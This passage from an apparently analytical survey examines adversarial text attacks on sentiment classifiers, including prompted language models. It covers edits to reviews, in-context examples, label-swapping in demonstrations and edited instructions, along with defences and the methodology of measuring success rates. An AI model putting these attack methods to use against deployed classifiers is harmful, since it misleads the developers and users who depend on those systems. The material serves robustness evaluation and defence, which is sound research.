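| Flan-T5-large | 94.8% | 0.5 points |
| ChatGPT | 92.9% | 3.3 points |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 90.3% | 2.2 points |
| Dolly 6B | 47.8% | 9.3 points |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1% | 15.4 points |

For the four models that did the task well, rewording the prompt typically changed accuracy by a few points at most. Vicuna's 21.1% probably has little to do with how well it judges sentiment. SST-2 has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, so a model that always gave the same label would score about 50%. Most of Vicuna's answers were probably not recognisable labels, and the wording of the prompt affected how often it gave a valid label.

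A small spread in accuracy can hide a larger change in the answers, because two templates can be equally accurate and wrong about different reviews. If the accuracies are a and b, and every answer is one of two labels, then:

|a − b| ≤ share of reviews with different answers ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

Two templates that both score 93% may disagree on from 0% to 14% of the reviews. An experimenter who tests the original reviews with one template and the edited reviews with the other could count some of these disagreements as successful attacks.

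Rewording can also make a review easier to attack without changing its label. A template may make the model more inclined to answer "negative" whatever the review says. To see the effect, it helps to convert the probabilities of the label words into log-odds:

log-odds = ln[p(positive) / p(negative)]

The log-odds are 0 at the decision boundary, above 0 when the predicted label is positive and below 0 when it is negative. Suppose that template B lowers the log-odds of every review by 1.5 compared with template A, and that an attack's edit moves a review's log-odds by 1.0 towards the wrong label. The table shows the probability of "positive" for two invented reviews.

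| Review | A, original | A, edited | B, original | B, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90% | 77% | 67% | 42% |
| Negative | 30% | 54% | 9% | 21% |

The model classifies both original reviews correctly with either template, but the attack flips the negative review under template A and the positive review under template B. Clean accuracy and attack success rate are therefore the same for both templates. Separate success rates for positive and negative reviews would show the difference.

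Real prompt templates are unlikely to shift every review's score by the same amount. Holtzman and colleagues adjust for how likely each answer is in its context, which could remove part of a shift common to all reviews but not a change that affects only some of them.

### Showing an edited review to another template

Most of the attacks described so far stop as soon as the label changes, so the edited review may be only just past the decision boundary. A new template can move it back with a small shift in the log-odds. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of "positive" to 45% under one template, the log-odds are −0.20. A template that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises them to 0.30, a probability of 57%, and the label is positive again.

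An attacker who expects the prompt to change can keep editing the input text until the model is, say, 90% confident in the wrong label. The extra edits make the attack less dependent on the prompt's wording, but they use more of the perturbation budget.

Suppose a model classifies the same 100 reviews correctly with prompt templates A and B. An attack using template A edits the reviews and flips the model's label on 40 of them. With template B, the model mislabels only 15 of those 40 edited reviews. A new attack that starts from the original reviews and searches for edits using template B flips 38.

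| Figure reported | Success rate | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack under A only | 40% | The attack works on two in five reviews, with no information about B |
| Edits made under A, tested under B | 15% | B is much more robust than A |
| Average of the two direct attacks | 39% | The templates are about equally vulnerable |
| Direct attack under the worst template | 40% | The attack flips at most 40% under either template |

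The 15% success rate applies to an attacker who prepared the reviews before the developer changed the prompt and cannot query the new version. It makes B look much more robust than it is. Rewording the prompt made 25 of the 40 edits useless, but the fresh attack does almost as well under B as under A.

Reporting only the success rate under template A would give a reasonable idea of the rate under template B, but only by luck. The average and the worst case are better evidence because they come from direct attacks under both templates. Most of the edits depend on the wording, though, and neither figure shows this. Averaging the 40% for an attacker who can query the current prompt with the 15% for one who cannot would give 27.5%, which doesn't describe either attacker.

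A developer who has not yet chosen a template may want to know the highest success rate across templates, as long as the number of templates tested is also given. The highest of 50 measured rates will usually be higher than the highest of two, partly by chance. A difference of two reviews in 100 is too small to show that template B is safer than template A.

The fresh attack under B can miss vulnerable reviews, since some of the 15 edits from A that also worked under B may be for reviews it failed to flip. Between 38 and 53 of the 100 reviews therefore have a known edit that works under B. An attacker who doesn't know which template is in use can score every candidate edit under both and keep the one that does the most damage on average, but this takes twice as many queries.

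To separate these effects, an experimenter has to attack the same reviews under every template and then test each set of edits under all the other templates. The experimenter should use only reviews that the model classifies correctly under every template before the attack. Otherwise, the success rates will have different denominators.

The direct attacks in the previous section do not include this comparison, so they show little about how much success rates depend on the wording alone.

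### Changing the solved examples

There is better evidence on the solved examples. In *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2024) kept one template for each dataset and changed how they chose the examples. They ran TextBugger and TextFooler directly against the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no instruction tuning, and allowed edits only to the test review. The sentiment prompts had no instruction, and each solved example consisted of "Review:", a review, "Sentiment:" and the review's label.

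Some prompts used random examples from the training data. For the others, a retriever picked the examples most similar to the review. BM25 measures similarity by shared words, while SBERT and Instructor compare embeddings. The table shows success rates for prompts that contain eight examples. CR is a set of customer reviews of products.

| Examples chosen by | SST-2, TextBugger | SST-2, TextFooler | MR, TextBugger | MR, TextFooler | CR, TextBugger | CR, TextFooler |
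|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 37.3% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 46.7% | 35.5% | 52.4% |
| BM25 | 43.4% | 45.9% | 38.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% | 47.4% |
| SBERT | 33.0% | 33.0% | 38.5% | 46.1% | 31.3% | 46.3% |
| Instructor | 38.3% | 32.6% | 37.5% | 47.3% | 34.6% | 39.4% |

These results come from running TextFooler directly against a prompted sentiment classifier, which the studies of instruction-tuned models in the previous section did not do. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% in every case, so the classifiers were working properly.

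Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieved examples make the model more robust to edited test texts. They report an average success rate 4.87 points lower with examples retrieved by Instructor than with random ones, across three attacks and six datasets, only three of which concern sentiment. On MR, retrieval barely changed TextFooler's success rate and slightly raised TextBugger's. On SST-2, BM25 raised both. Instructor had a larger effect on TextFooler, lowering its success rate by 11 points on SST-2 and 13 on CR.

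Both SST-2 figures for SBERT are 33.01%. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the figures deserve some caution.

The choice of examples in the prompt can change an attack's success rate by more than ten points, but whether the rate rises or falls depends on the dataset, the attack and the retriever. Yu and colleagues suggest that similar examples give the model extra information when an edit has obscured a word. In a deployed system, the retriever would also receive the edited review, so a misspelling or synonym might change which examples it picks.

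kNN-ICL blends the model's answer with the labels of training texts that produced similar output probabilities. Compared with prompting with random examples, it lowered TextBugger's success rate on CR from 35.5% to 19.9% but raised it on SST-2 from 37.3% to 41.0%.

### Attacks on the solved examples

An attacker can mislead the model without changing the review by editing the solved examples in the prompt. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvICL, which makes small edits to the text of these examples. The paper found that including more examples can make the model more vulnerable to the attack, and that the edited examples can also mislead the model about inputs the attacker has not seen.

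AdvICL succeeded 33.6% of the time when Yu and colleagues ran it on SST-2 with random examples, changing at most 15% of the text. Their own attack, Swap-Labels, changes the labels but not the wording. It replaces each label in turn with a meaningless word to find the most influential ones, then flips those until the model's answer changes. Swap-Labels succeeded 92.3% of the time, or 63.0% when it had to keep the original number of positive and negative labels.

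The high rates are hard to compare with those for edited reviews. If the examples label praise as negative and complaints as positive, a model that copies this labelling may be following the prompt correctly. Such prompts also confused people. In a small test on RTE, where the task is to judge whether one text supports another, participants answered 63% of questions correctly after Swap-Labels, compared with 87% after TextFooler and 84% after TextBugger.

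Instruction tuning may make a model less dependent on the examples in its prompt. Yu and colleagues transferred Swap-Labels prompts to other models on RTE and found the attack less effective against instruction-tuned ones. They did not repeat this test on sentiment.

Edited examples can also serve as a defence. Yu and colleagues' DARD method attacks the training texts and adds the successful edits, with their correct labels, to the pool of examples the retriever chooses from. On RTE, three attacks had an average success rate of 74.1% with the BM25 retriever and no defence. With DARD, the average was 63.0% using BM25, 58.5% using SBERT and 71.7% using Instructor. The effect on sentiment classification is unknown.

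### Attacks on the instruction

In its main experiment, *PromptRobust* edited the instruction and left the reviews unchanged. Because an edit to the instruction can affect every answer instead of just one, the attack searches for the version that raises the model's total loss over the dataset. This takes a lot of computation, since finding one edited instruction took an average of about 100 passes through the data.

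Zhu and colleagues adapted seven attacks. TextBugger and DeepWordBug misspelled words in the instruction, while TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK replaced words with other words. A fifth attack added a random string to the end, and a sixth added a phrase such as "and true is true". The seventh translated instructions written in six other languages into English.

They measured the damage with the performance drop rate (PDR):

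PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the edited instruction / accuracy with the original instruction)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, the PDR is 1 − 75/90, or 16.7%. As with the accuracy drops on AdvGLUE, this is the minimum share of correct answers that the edit flipped. The true share is higher if the edit also corrected some errors. A negative PDR means the edited instruction worked better than the original.

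For each type of prompt, Zhu and colleagues attacked the three instructions that had worked best. The table gives the average PDR on SST-2 across all attacks and prompts.

| Model | Average PDR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 3% | 12 points |
| Flan-T5-large | 4% | 11 points |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 29 points |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | 24% | 33 points |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 38 points |
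| Vicuna 13B | 83% | 26 points |

These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. Attacking GPT-4 directly was too expensive, so it was tested on instructions edited to mislead ChatGPT. According to the paper, GPT-4 was more robust than ChatGPT to these instructions on every task, but its average performance drop on SST-2 was larger than ChatGPT's.

TextFooler reduced accuracy by an average of 35% across the models, BERT-ATTACK by 34%, TextBugger by 25% and DeepWordBug by 18%. Vicuna's drop accounts for more than half of the overall average. Vicuna did poorly with ordinary prompts, so much of its drop may again come from answers that were not labels.

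The standard deviations are so large that the averages don't describe a typical edited instruction. If every edit either had no effect or reduced accuracy to zero, an average drop of 24% would come with a standard deviation of 43 points. GPT-4's standard deviation was close to this, at 38 points. Many of the edited instructions probably did little harm, while a few made the classifier almost useless.

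Some of the edits also changed what the instruction meant. One turned a request to choose between two labels into an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful". Five volunteers judged a sample of 100 edited instructions and found at least 85% acceptable. Excluding the unacceptable ones changed the average drop on SST-2 only slightly, from 35% to 33% for TextFooler and from 34% to 30% for BERT-ATTACK.

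Including three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average performance drop on SST-2 from 28% to 31% down to 22% to 24%, perhaps because the examples show the model what to do even when the instruction is garbled. Edits that harmed one model rarely did the same harm to others. TextFooler's edits reduced ChatGPT's performance by an average of 32% over all tasks, but some of the edits that most damaged ChatGPT's performance reduced Flan-T5's by only 4%.

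### Edited reviews with edited instructions

Zhu and colleagues also combined edited instructions with AdvGLUE's edited reviews, and reported results only for GPT-4. The sentiment percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 148, the size of the public AdvGLUE set, so each row in the table probably comes from a single instruction.

| Instruction | Correct answers on the edited reviews | Accuracy |
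|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 of 148 | 63.5% |
| Random string added | 103 of 148 | 69.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 98 of 148 | 66.2% |
| TextBugger | 87 of 148 | 58.8% |
| "True is true" phrase added | 75 of 148 | 50.7% |
| TextFooler | 3 of 148 | 2.0% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0 of 148 | 0.0% |
| Translated | 0 of 148 | 0.0% |

GPT-4 probably scored zero because the instruction no longer produced answers that the harness could recognise. For instance, a translated instruction might ask for the tone of a sentence without mentioning "positive" or "negative". The score does not mean that GPT-4 misunderstood every review, since it would have been right about half the time if it had simply favoured one label.

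The first five rows are more informative. They use the same reviews, but accuracy ranged from 50.7% to 69.6%. GPT-4 gave nine more correct answers with a random string at the end of the instruction than with the original wording, and 19 fewer with an irrelevant phrase. Measuring GPT-4's robustness with AdvGLUE and a single template could therefore give quite different results depending on small details of the prompt.

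GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences was 96.1% with the original instruction. There is no such figure for the edited instructions, so the table cannot show whether those instructions made GPT-4 more vulnerable to edited reviews or just worse at classifying reviews in general.

### Repairing a damaged instruction

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tested ways to undo adversarial edits to instructions on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5-large. They used TextFooler and DeepWordBug to attack six instructions for each task, and barred the attacks from changing stop words or the label words, which removes one way for an edited instruction to produce unreadable answers. The attacks kept searching for a more damaging instruction until they reached a query limit or ran out of valid edits, rather than stopping at a set level of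 damage.

In self-denoising, the developer gives the model the damaged instruction with a few examples of repairs and asks it to restore the original wording. The model then classifies the reviews using the repaired instruction. An iterative version repeats the repair until the text stops changing, up to five times. The table shows the average PDR on SST-2 for both models and both attacks.

| Method | PDR on SST-2 |
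|---|---|
| No protection | 13.4% |
| Replacing words to make the instruction more predictable | 17.2% |
| Majority vote over several repaired instructions | 8.6% |
| Training the model to represent damaged and original instructions alike | 8.0% |
| Self-denoising | 7.7% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 6.5% |
| Iterative self-denoising with a fine-tuned model | 3.6% |

For a classifier with 95% accuracy, a PDR of 13.4% means a fall to about 82%. With iterative self-denoising, accuracy would fall only to 89%, and with the fine-tuned version, only to 92%. The fine-tuned model was trained on pairs of damaged and original texts from AdvGLUE and PromptBench. The test instructions also came from PromptBench, so the fine-tuned model's advantage might be smaller on unfamiliar prompts.

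Misspellings were easier to repair than synonyms. Averaged over the study's three tasks, iterative self-denoising removed 81% of the drop caused by DeepWordBug and 28% of the drop caused by TextFooler. A misspelled word is easy for the model to locate, but a sentence with a poor synonym may contain no obvious error.

Agrawal and colleagues repaired only the instruction, which in most sentiment classifiers the developer writes and can proofread. Outsiders write the reviews, and the results for TextFooler suggest that repairing these in the same way would help less against synonym attacks than against misspellings.

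### Training on noisy instructions

Another approach is to make the model less sensitive to the instruction through training. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on tasks whose instructions they had damaged in six ways, including shuffling, cutting and replacing words at random. During training, they also added a small change δ to the embeddings of the input, in the direction that raised the loss. With X for the input with a noisy instruction, y for the correct answer and λ for a weight, the model learned to reduce:

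L(X, y) + λL(X + δ, y)

The change δ starts smaller when the noise has already altered the instruction a lot, so that δ and the noise together do not overwhelm the training.

The table gives F1 scores on SST-2. F1 measures classification performance, accounting for both missed and mistaken labels. The right-hand column uses the best kind of noise for each model.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Noisy instruction tuning |
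|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 96.73 | 97.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.80 | 97.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.40 | 98.16 |

The gains are less than one point. If the test used SST-2's 872 labelled development sentences, Llama 3 classified only about seven more of them correctly. Choosing the best of six kinds of noise may also exaggerate the benefit, since two of the six lowered Llama 3's score when Bai and colleagues used a simpler measure of how much the noise altered the instruction.

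Bai and colleagues describe the tuned models as more robust, but they report no scores under attacked instructions or attacked reviews. Their sentiment results show a slightly better fine-tuned classifier. To test whether it also resists attacks better, they would need to run an attack such as TextFooler against the model with and without the noisy training, once on the instruction and once on the reviews.

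## How much do success rates depend on the perturbation budget, and do the edited texts keep their sentiment?

Loosening any limit in the perturbation budget tends to raise the success rate. A longer search finds more of the edits that the rules already allow, while looser rules about which edits are allowed also admit some that change what the review says. Most experiments that vary these limits used fine-tuned classifiers, so they show how strongly a success rate can depend on the budget, but not what the rate would be for a prompted model.

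### Removing TextFooler's similarity check

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT with and without the check that compares each edited sentence with the original. The success rates in the table are calculated from their accuracy figures.

| | MR, with check | MR, without | IMDB, with check | IMDB, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 6.2% | 13.6% | 11.2% |
| Attack success rate | 86.6% | 92.8% | 85.0% | 87.7% |
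| Words changed | 16.7% | 14.8% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Queries per text | 166 | 131 | 1,134 | 884 |
| Average similarity | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Removing the check raised the success rate by only six points on MR and three on IMDB. The attack also changed fewer words without the check, because a worse synonym often has a larger effect on the classifier's prediction. A low share of changed words therefore doesn't prove that the edits are mild.

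The check excludes some replacements that TextFooler would otherwise make. In a sentence comparing a film to "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when the check was on and with "mise" when it was off. In another, "expressive" became "affective" with the check and "diction" without it.

The small effect on the success rate suggests that the check was already loose. Even with the check, the edited MR sentences had an average similarity of 0.65, well below the 0.8 that TextBugger requires.

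### Making the similarity limits stricter

Tightening the limits has a much larger effect. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits preserved the meaning of a text, and used the answers to set stricter thresholds for word and sentence similarity. When they applied these thresholds and added a grammar checker, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, even though its search stayed the same. All three limits changed together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to the fall.

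Some of the edits that still succeed are tiny. One changed "film" to "films" in a sentence advising readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, which flipped BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The edited sentence is still clearly negative to a reader, so strict limits do not eliminate adversarial examples.

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested three attacks under tighter limits, using 500 texts from each of three sentiment datasets. An attack could change at most 40% of the words, could not change names or pronouns, and had to keep a sentence similarity of 0.9 to the original. The attacks were TextFooler, BAE (which replaces a word with one that BERT predicts for the gap), and the paper's own LLM-Attack, which gets synonyms from a language model. The table gives success rates against fine-tuned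 BERT.

| Attack and limits | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, stricter | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, stricter | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack, stricter | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under stricter limits, TextFooler's success rate fell by 58 points on the single sentences of MR but only 23 on the full reviews of IMDB. A long review gives the attack more words to try, so it is more likely to find a replacement that passes every check. Success rates measured on single sentences under strict limits may therefore greatly understate the rates on whole reviews.

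The closest comparison on prompted sentiment classifiers is PromptAttack. Its success rate against GPT-3.5 on SST-2 fell from 89.20% to 56.00% when Xu and colleagues filtered out heavy edits. The budget therefore matters for prompted models too, though the effect could be larger or smaller for TextFooler or TextBugger.

### The share of words changed

A percentage cap on changed words restricts attacks on short MR sentences more than attacks on longer IMDB reviews. In a 20-word MR sentence, a 10% cap allows two changes and a 15% cap allows three. TextFooler changed an average of 16.7% of the words in MR sentences when it attacked BERT, so even the 15% cap used for AdvGLUE would rule out many of its successes. The same cap would affect far fewer IMDB reviews, where the average was 6.1%. With a limit of two word swaps and strict similarity rules, HotFlip succeeded only 2% of the time.

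TextFooler itself has no cap on how many words it can replace. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes running it on 170 IMDB reviews against a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. The attack failed on only one review, after replacing 40.3% of the words. Readers rated the naturalness of reviews from 1 to 5, and this review's rating fell by 2.67 points.

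Across all the attacks in that experiment, texts with more replaced words tended to read less naturally, but the correlation was only −0.31. Squaring it shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 10% of the variation. The choice of words evidently matters a good deal too, since replacing one adjective with its opposite can harm a review more than substituting ten harmless synonyms.

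### The number of queries

TextFooler spends most of its queries learning which replacements work on the review in front of it. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, moved this work to a preparation stage. They took the 200 most frequent content words in IMDB reviews, ran a modified TextFooler on reviews that contained them, and recorded which replacements flipped the label and in which direction. Each replacement then received a score:

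score = fall in confidence + local importance + frequency of success − loss of similarity

Local importance comes from a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the review. A further bonus or penalty depends on whether the replacement worked in earlier attacks.

To attack a new review, the program queries the classifier for the review's label and picks the matching list, because replacements that turn positive reviews negative seldom turn negative ones positive. It applies the highest-scoring replacements until the label flips or it has tried 30, then undoes any that weren't needed to flip it. The table compares this attack with others on 1,000 IMDB reviews, using a fine-tuned BERT as the classifier. E2A is an earlier attack that learns word importance from separate training texts. SememePSO searches with a large population of edited texts.

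| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,624 |
| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,439 |
| TextBugger | 91.85% | 7.43% | 735 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 107 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39 |
| Prepared list, from the target model | 98.51% | 5.43% | 29 |
| Prepared list, from a similar model | 97.73% | 5.03% | 31 |

The last row is the most important for a real attacker because the preparation did not use the target. A limit on queries would do little to stop someone who had first prepared on a similar model. The counts in the row above exclude the preparation, which did use the target.

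The average of 107 queries that Enhos and colleagues report for TextFooler cannot come from complete runs on full-length IMDB reviews, because ranking the words of an average review takes about 215 queries before the first replacement. They may have shortened the reviews or left the ranking out of the count. TextFooler averaged 515 queries in the RoBERTa experiment and 1,134 in its original paper, so an attack's query count depends heavily on the experiment.

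The experiment let each attack use as many queries as its own rules allowed and did not record the success rate under a fixed limit, such as 100 queries. Markov's inequality gives a minimum for that rate from the average number of queries. If successful attacks need m queries on average, the share that need k or more is at most m / k. For the list prepared on a similar model, m is about 31, so at most 31% of its successes needed 100 queries or more. At least 69% of those successes would still occur with a limit of 100, so the success rate would be at least 0.69 × 97.73%, or about 67%. PWWS averages more than 1,000 queries, so the inequality gives no minimum above zero for it at this limit.

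The printed score also appears to contain a sign error. Enhos and colleagues define the loss of similarity as the similarity with the replacement minus the similarity without it. This difference is negative when a replacement distorts the review, so subtracting it raises the score, although they state that distortion should lower it. The code may compute the score correctly, but if it follows the printed formula, the attack gives higher scores to replacements that change the meaning more.

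### The breadth of the search

Two attacks with the same constraints on the text can still differ in how many combinations of edits they explore. Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to TextFooler's greedy search and to Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search, which keeps a population of edited texts and combines them. The genetic search succeeded more often, although the published success rates had favoured TextFooler.

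A weak search can also make a defence look better than it is, as Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found with a document retriever in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained one copy of the retriever on passages with simple edits, such as inserted letters and swapped words. They then used the same kinds of edits to attack both that copy and one that had not been trained on edited passages.

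| | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Versions kept at each step | 8 | 16 |
| Variants made of each version | 8 | 16 |
| Maximum steps | 128 | 512 |
| Maximum candidates scored | 8,192 | 131,072 |

The training seemed to reduce the attack's success rate much more against the smaller search than against the larger one. Part of this apparent protection arose because fooling the defended model took more edits or a better combination of them, and the smaller search stopped before finding them.

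In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, a passage about trees reached the top of the results for a question about caffeine only after 407 edits, when half of it was gibberish. A search limited to 128 steps would have failed. The gibberish does not matter in their test, because the passage is irrelevant to caffeine however garbled it becomes, but a film review with 407 such edits might express no opinion at all. For sentiment, it is therefore more useful to search longer within strict limits on the text than to allow hundreds of edits.

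### Do readers still see the same sentiment?

Jin and colleagues tested whether edited sentences keep their sentiment, using 100 MR sentences that TextFooler had edited to fool an LSTM. Two native English speakers completed each task. In one, they labelled the sentiment of a shuffled mixture of original and edited sentences, and both versions of a sentence received the same label in 92% of cases. In another, they rated the grammar of the edited sentences at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals.

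With 100 pairs, the 95% Wilson interval for the 92% agreement is 85% to 96%. Some of the disagreements may be unrelated to the edits, since people sometimes label even an unedited sentence differently. On the other hand, TextFooler had to change more words to fool BERT (16.7%) than to fool the LSTM (14.9%), so the edits that fooled BERT may have preserved the sentiment slightly less often.

In the RoBERTa experiment, researchers asked 43 crowd workers to attack the classifier by hand, replacing one word at a time while a web page showed how its confidence changed. The workers had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They flipped the classifier's label for 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice task without those two rules. A separate group then rated the sentiment of every edited review from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive).

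The last column in this table is the success rate multiplied by the share of flipped reviews that kept their sentiment. "Genetic" is a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack.

| Who or what made the edits | Success rate | Flipped reviews that kept their sentiment | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
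| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| Crowd workers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

The 93% for TextFooler is close to Jin and colleagues' 92%, although the classifier, the reviews and the researchers were different. People did much worse than the programs. They probably replaced words that carried the opinion with weaker or opposite ones, which is an easy way to change both a classifier's answer and a reader's. But they needed far fewer queries, an average of 10.9 for a successful edit, not counting the queries used to highlight important words for them.

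The figures somewhat favor all the attacks because the analysis excluded 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, the middle of the scale. A review that once expressed a clear opinion and now seems neutral has arguably lost its sentiment, and counting these texts as failures would lower the percentages.

Failed edits kept the sentiment more often than successful ones did. Among the failed edits, 90% of the crowd workers', 98% of the genetic attack's and 97% of BAE's kept it. We would expect this from a good classifier, which changes its answer when an edit turns praise into criticism. Invalid edits are therefore overrepresented among flipped reviews, and an experimenter has to check those reviews rather than a random sample of the attack's output.

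Enhos and colleagues also had five English teachers each label 100 reviews edited by their attack. An average of 95.6 kept the original sentiment, but the teachers rated the edited reviews' similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and often called the writing clunky or unnatural.

### Why the critics report worse results

Morris and colleagues asked people whether edits by TextFooler and the genetic attack preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 they consider necessary. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, reported a similarity score of 0.91 out of 1 for TextFooler.

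The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. Jin and colleagues asked people to rate two sentences as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

An edit can change a review's meaning without changing its sentiment, and sentiment is what matters when testing a sentiment classifier. In one review from the RoBERTa experiment, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which means nearly the opposite, and the classifier called the review positive. Readers still gave it the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0, because the rest of the review was scathing. The edited review is a valid adversarial example under the strict definition, but it would fail a test of preserved meaning.

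A single sentence has less text to offset a bad replacement. In an MR example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a reader might well judge the edited text negative too.

The fall to under 20% is therefore larger than the correction needed to account for changed sentiment, because the stricter limits also remove edits that are ungrammatical or change a detail but leave the opinion clear. A success rate under 20% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who wants the edited text to pass as a careful paraphrase.

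Morris and colleagues found further evidence that TextFooler's original edits are poor. Adding its texts to the training data made the classifier less accurate, but adding texts made under the stricter limits did not. The cause could be unnatural wording or wrong labels, since each edited text keeps its old label in training even if the edit changed the sentiment.

Wang, Wang and colleagues dispute whether the replacement words are synonyms. They cite earlier research that found only a small fraction of true synonyms among an attack's candidates, so the attack may easily replace a word with its opposite or an unrelated word. In one of their examples, BAE changed "silly film" to "wonderful film". The earlier research also found that the Universal Sentence Encoder is insensitive to such substitutions, so the usual similarity check can't be relied on to catch them.

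Their own evaluation compared the three attacks under the stricter limits:

| Texts | Judgements that matched the correct label | Judgements that a computer had altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90.2% | not reported |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% |

All these percentages match whole numbers out of 92, as they would if two evaluators had each judged 46 texts per row. If so, the gap between TextFooler and the unedited texts is 11 judgements. This is evidence against TextFooler, but the sample is small, and the researchers were also presenting LLM-Attack as a replacement.

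Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021), in *ReinforceBug*, make a similar case against TextBugger and in favour of their own attack. They call TextBugger's success rate an overestimation because its edits damage spelling, meaning and web links. These are their results on Yelp reviews against a bidirectional LSTM:

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 44.88% | 21.89% | 0.67 |
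| TextFooler | 33.80% | 4.15% | 0.81 |
| ReinforceBug | 39.35% | 3.18% | 0.88 |

The comparison is unfair to the original TextBugger, which requires a similarity of at least 0.8 and so could not average 0.67. Sabir and colleagues must have used a version with a lower threshold or none. They also write that TextBugger changes more than 59% of the words, but the figures in their main results average about 30% over four datasets.

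Their measurements show that TextBugger makes heavy edits when no limit is set. Because software produced the similarity scores and error counts, they don't show that the sentiment changed. The best evidence on that is still Li and colleagues' own test, in which crowd workers gave the original label to edited texts almost as often as to unedited ones.

On sentiment alone, the attack designers' evaluations are fairly well supported. An independent experiment supports the figure of about 92% for TextFooler, and the lowest estimate, 78.3%, comes from a small test in which even unedited texts scored only 90.2%. The critics are more convincing about grammar, naturalness and exact meaning. Neither group's results extend to attacks with looser rules. For example, if the 70.4% label agreement for *LBA*'s edits against BERT also held against Llama 2, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 on MR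 would fall from 89.58% to about 63%.

### Correcting a success rate

Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 40 of those labels, for a success rate of 40%. Judges read the 40 edited reviews and find that 14 now express the opposite sentiment. The classifier's new label is right for those 14 and wrong for the other 26, so the valid success rate is 26%.

With c for the share of flips in which the sentiment really changed, the usual success rate S / C becomes:

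valid success rate = S × (1 − c) / C

Here c is 14 / 40, or 35%, and 40 × 0.65 / 100 is again 26%.

The corrected figure is a minimum. Most attacks stop at the first flip, so the attack tried no further edits on the 14 reviews with invalid edits. A different synonym might have fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment. The experimenter can check this by banning the rejected edits and rerunning the attack on those reviews.

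Judges make mistakes too, and it's easy to blame these on the attack. Let e be the share of unedited reviews that judges label wrongly. If they are equally unreliable on edited reviews, and an invalid edit always reverses the sentiment, the share of edited reviews that receive the original label is:

agreement = (1 − c)(1 − e) + c × e

The first term covers valid edits that the judges label correctly. The second covers invalid edits that they label wrongly, which by accident restores the original label. Solving for c gives:

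c = (1 − e − agreement) / (1 − 2e)

In Wang, Wang and colleagues' test of TextFooler, e is 9.8% and the agreement is 78.3%, so c is 0.119 / 0.804, or about 15%. Without the correction, nearly 22% of the edits would seem to have changed the sentiment. For LLM-Attack, c is about 1%.

An attack with more invalid edits may still find more real errors. Under the stricter limits on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 76.0% of the time and LLM-Attack 53.7%. Deducting 15% and 1% of these successes as invalid leaves about 65% and 53%. These estimates assume the few texts the evaluators read were typical of the IMDB reviews, which is uncertain.

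### Reporting success at several budgets

A single success rate shows how often an attack succeeds at one budget. Suppose an experimenter attacks two models and records how many queries each successful attack took. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Query limit | Success against model A | Success against model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 5% |
| 50 | 35% | 12% |
| 100 | 45% | 30% |
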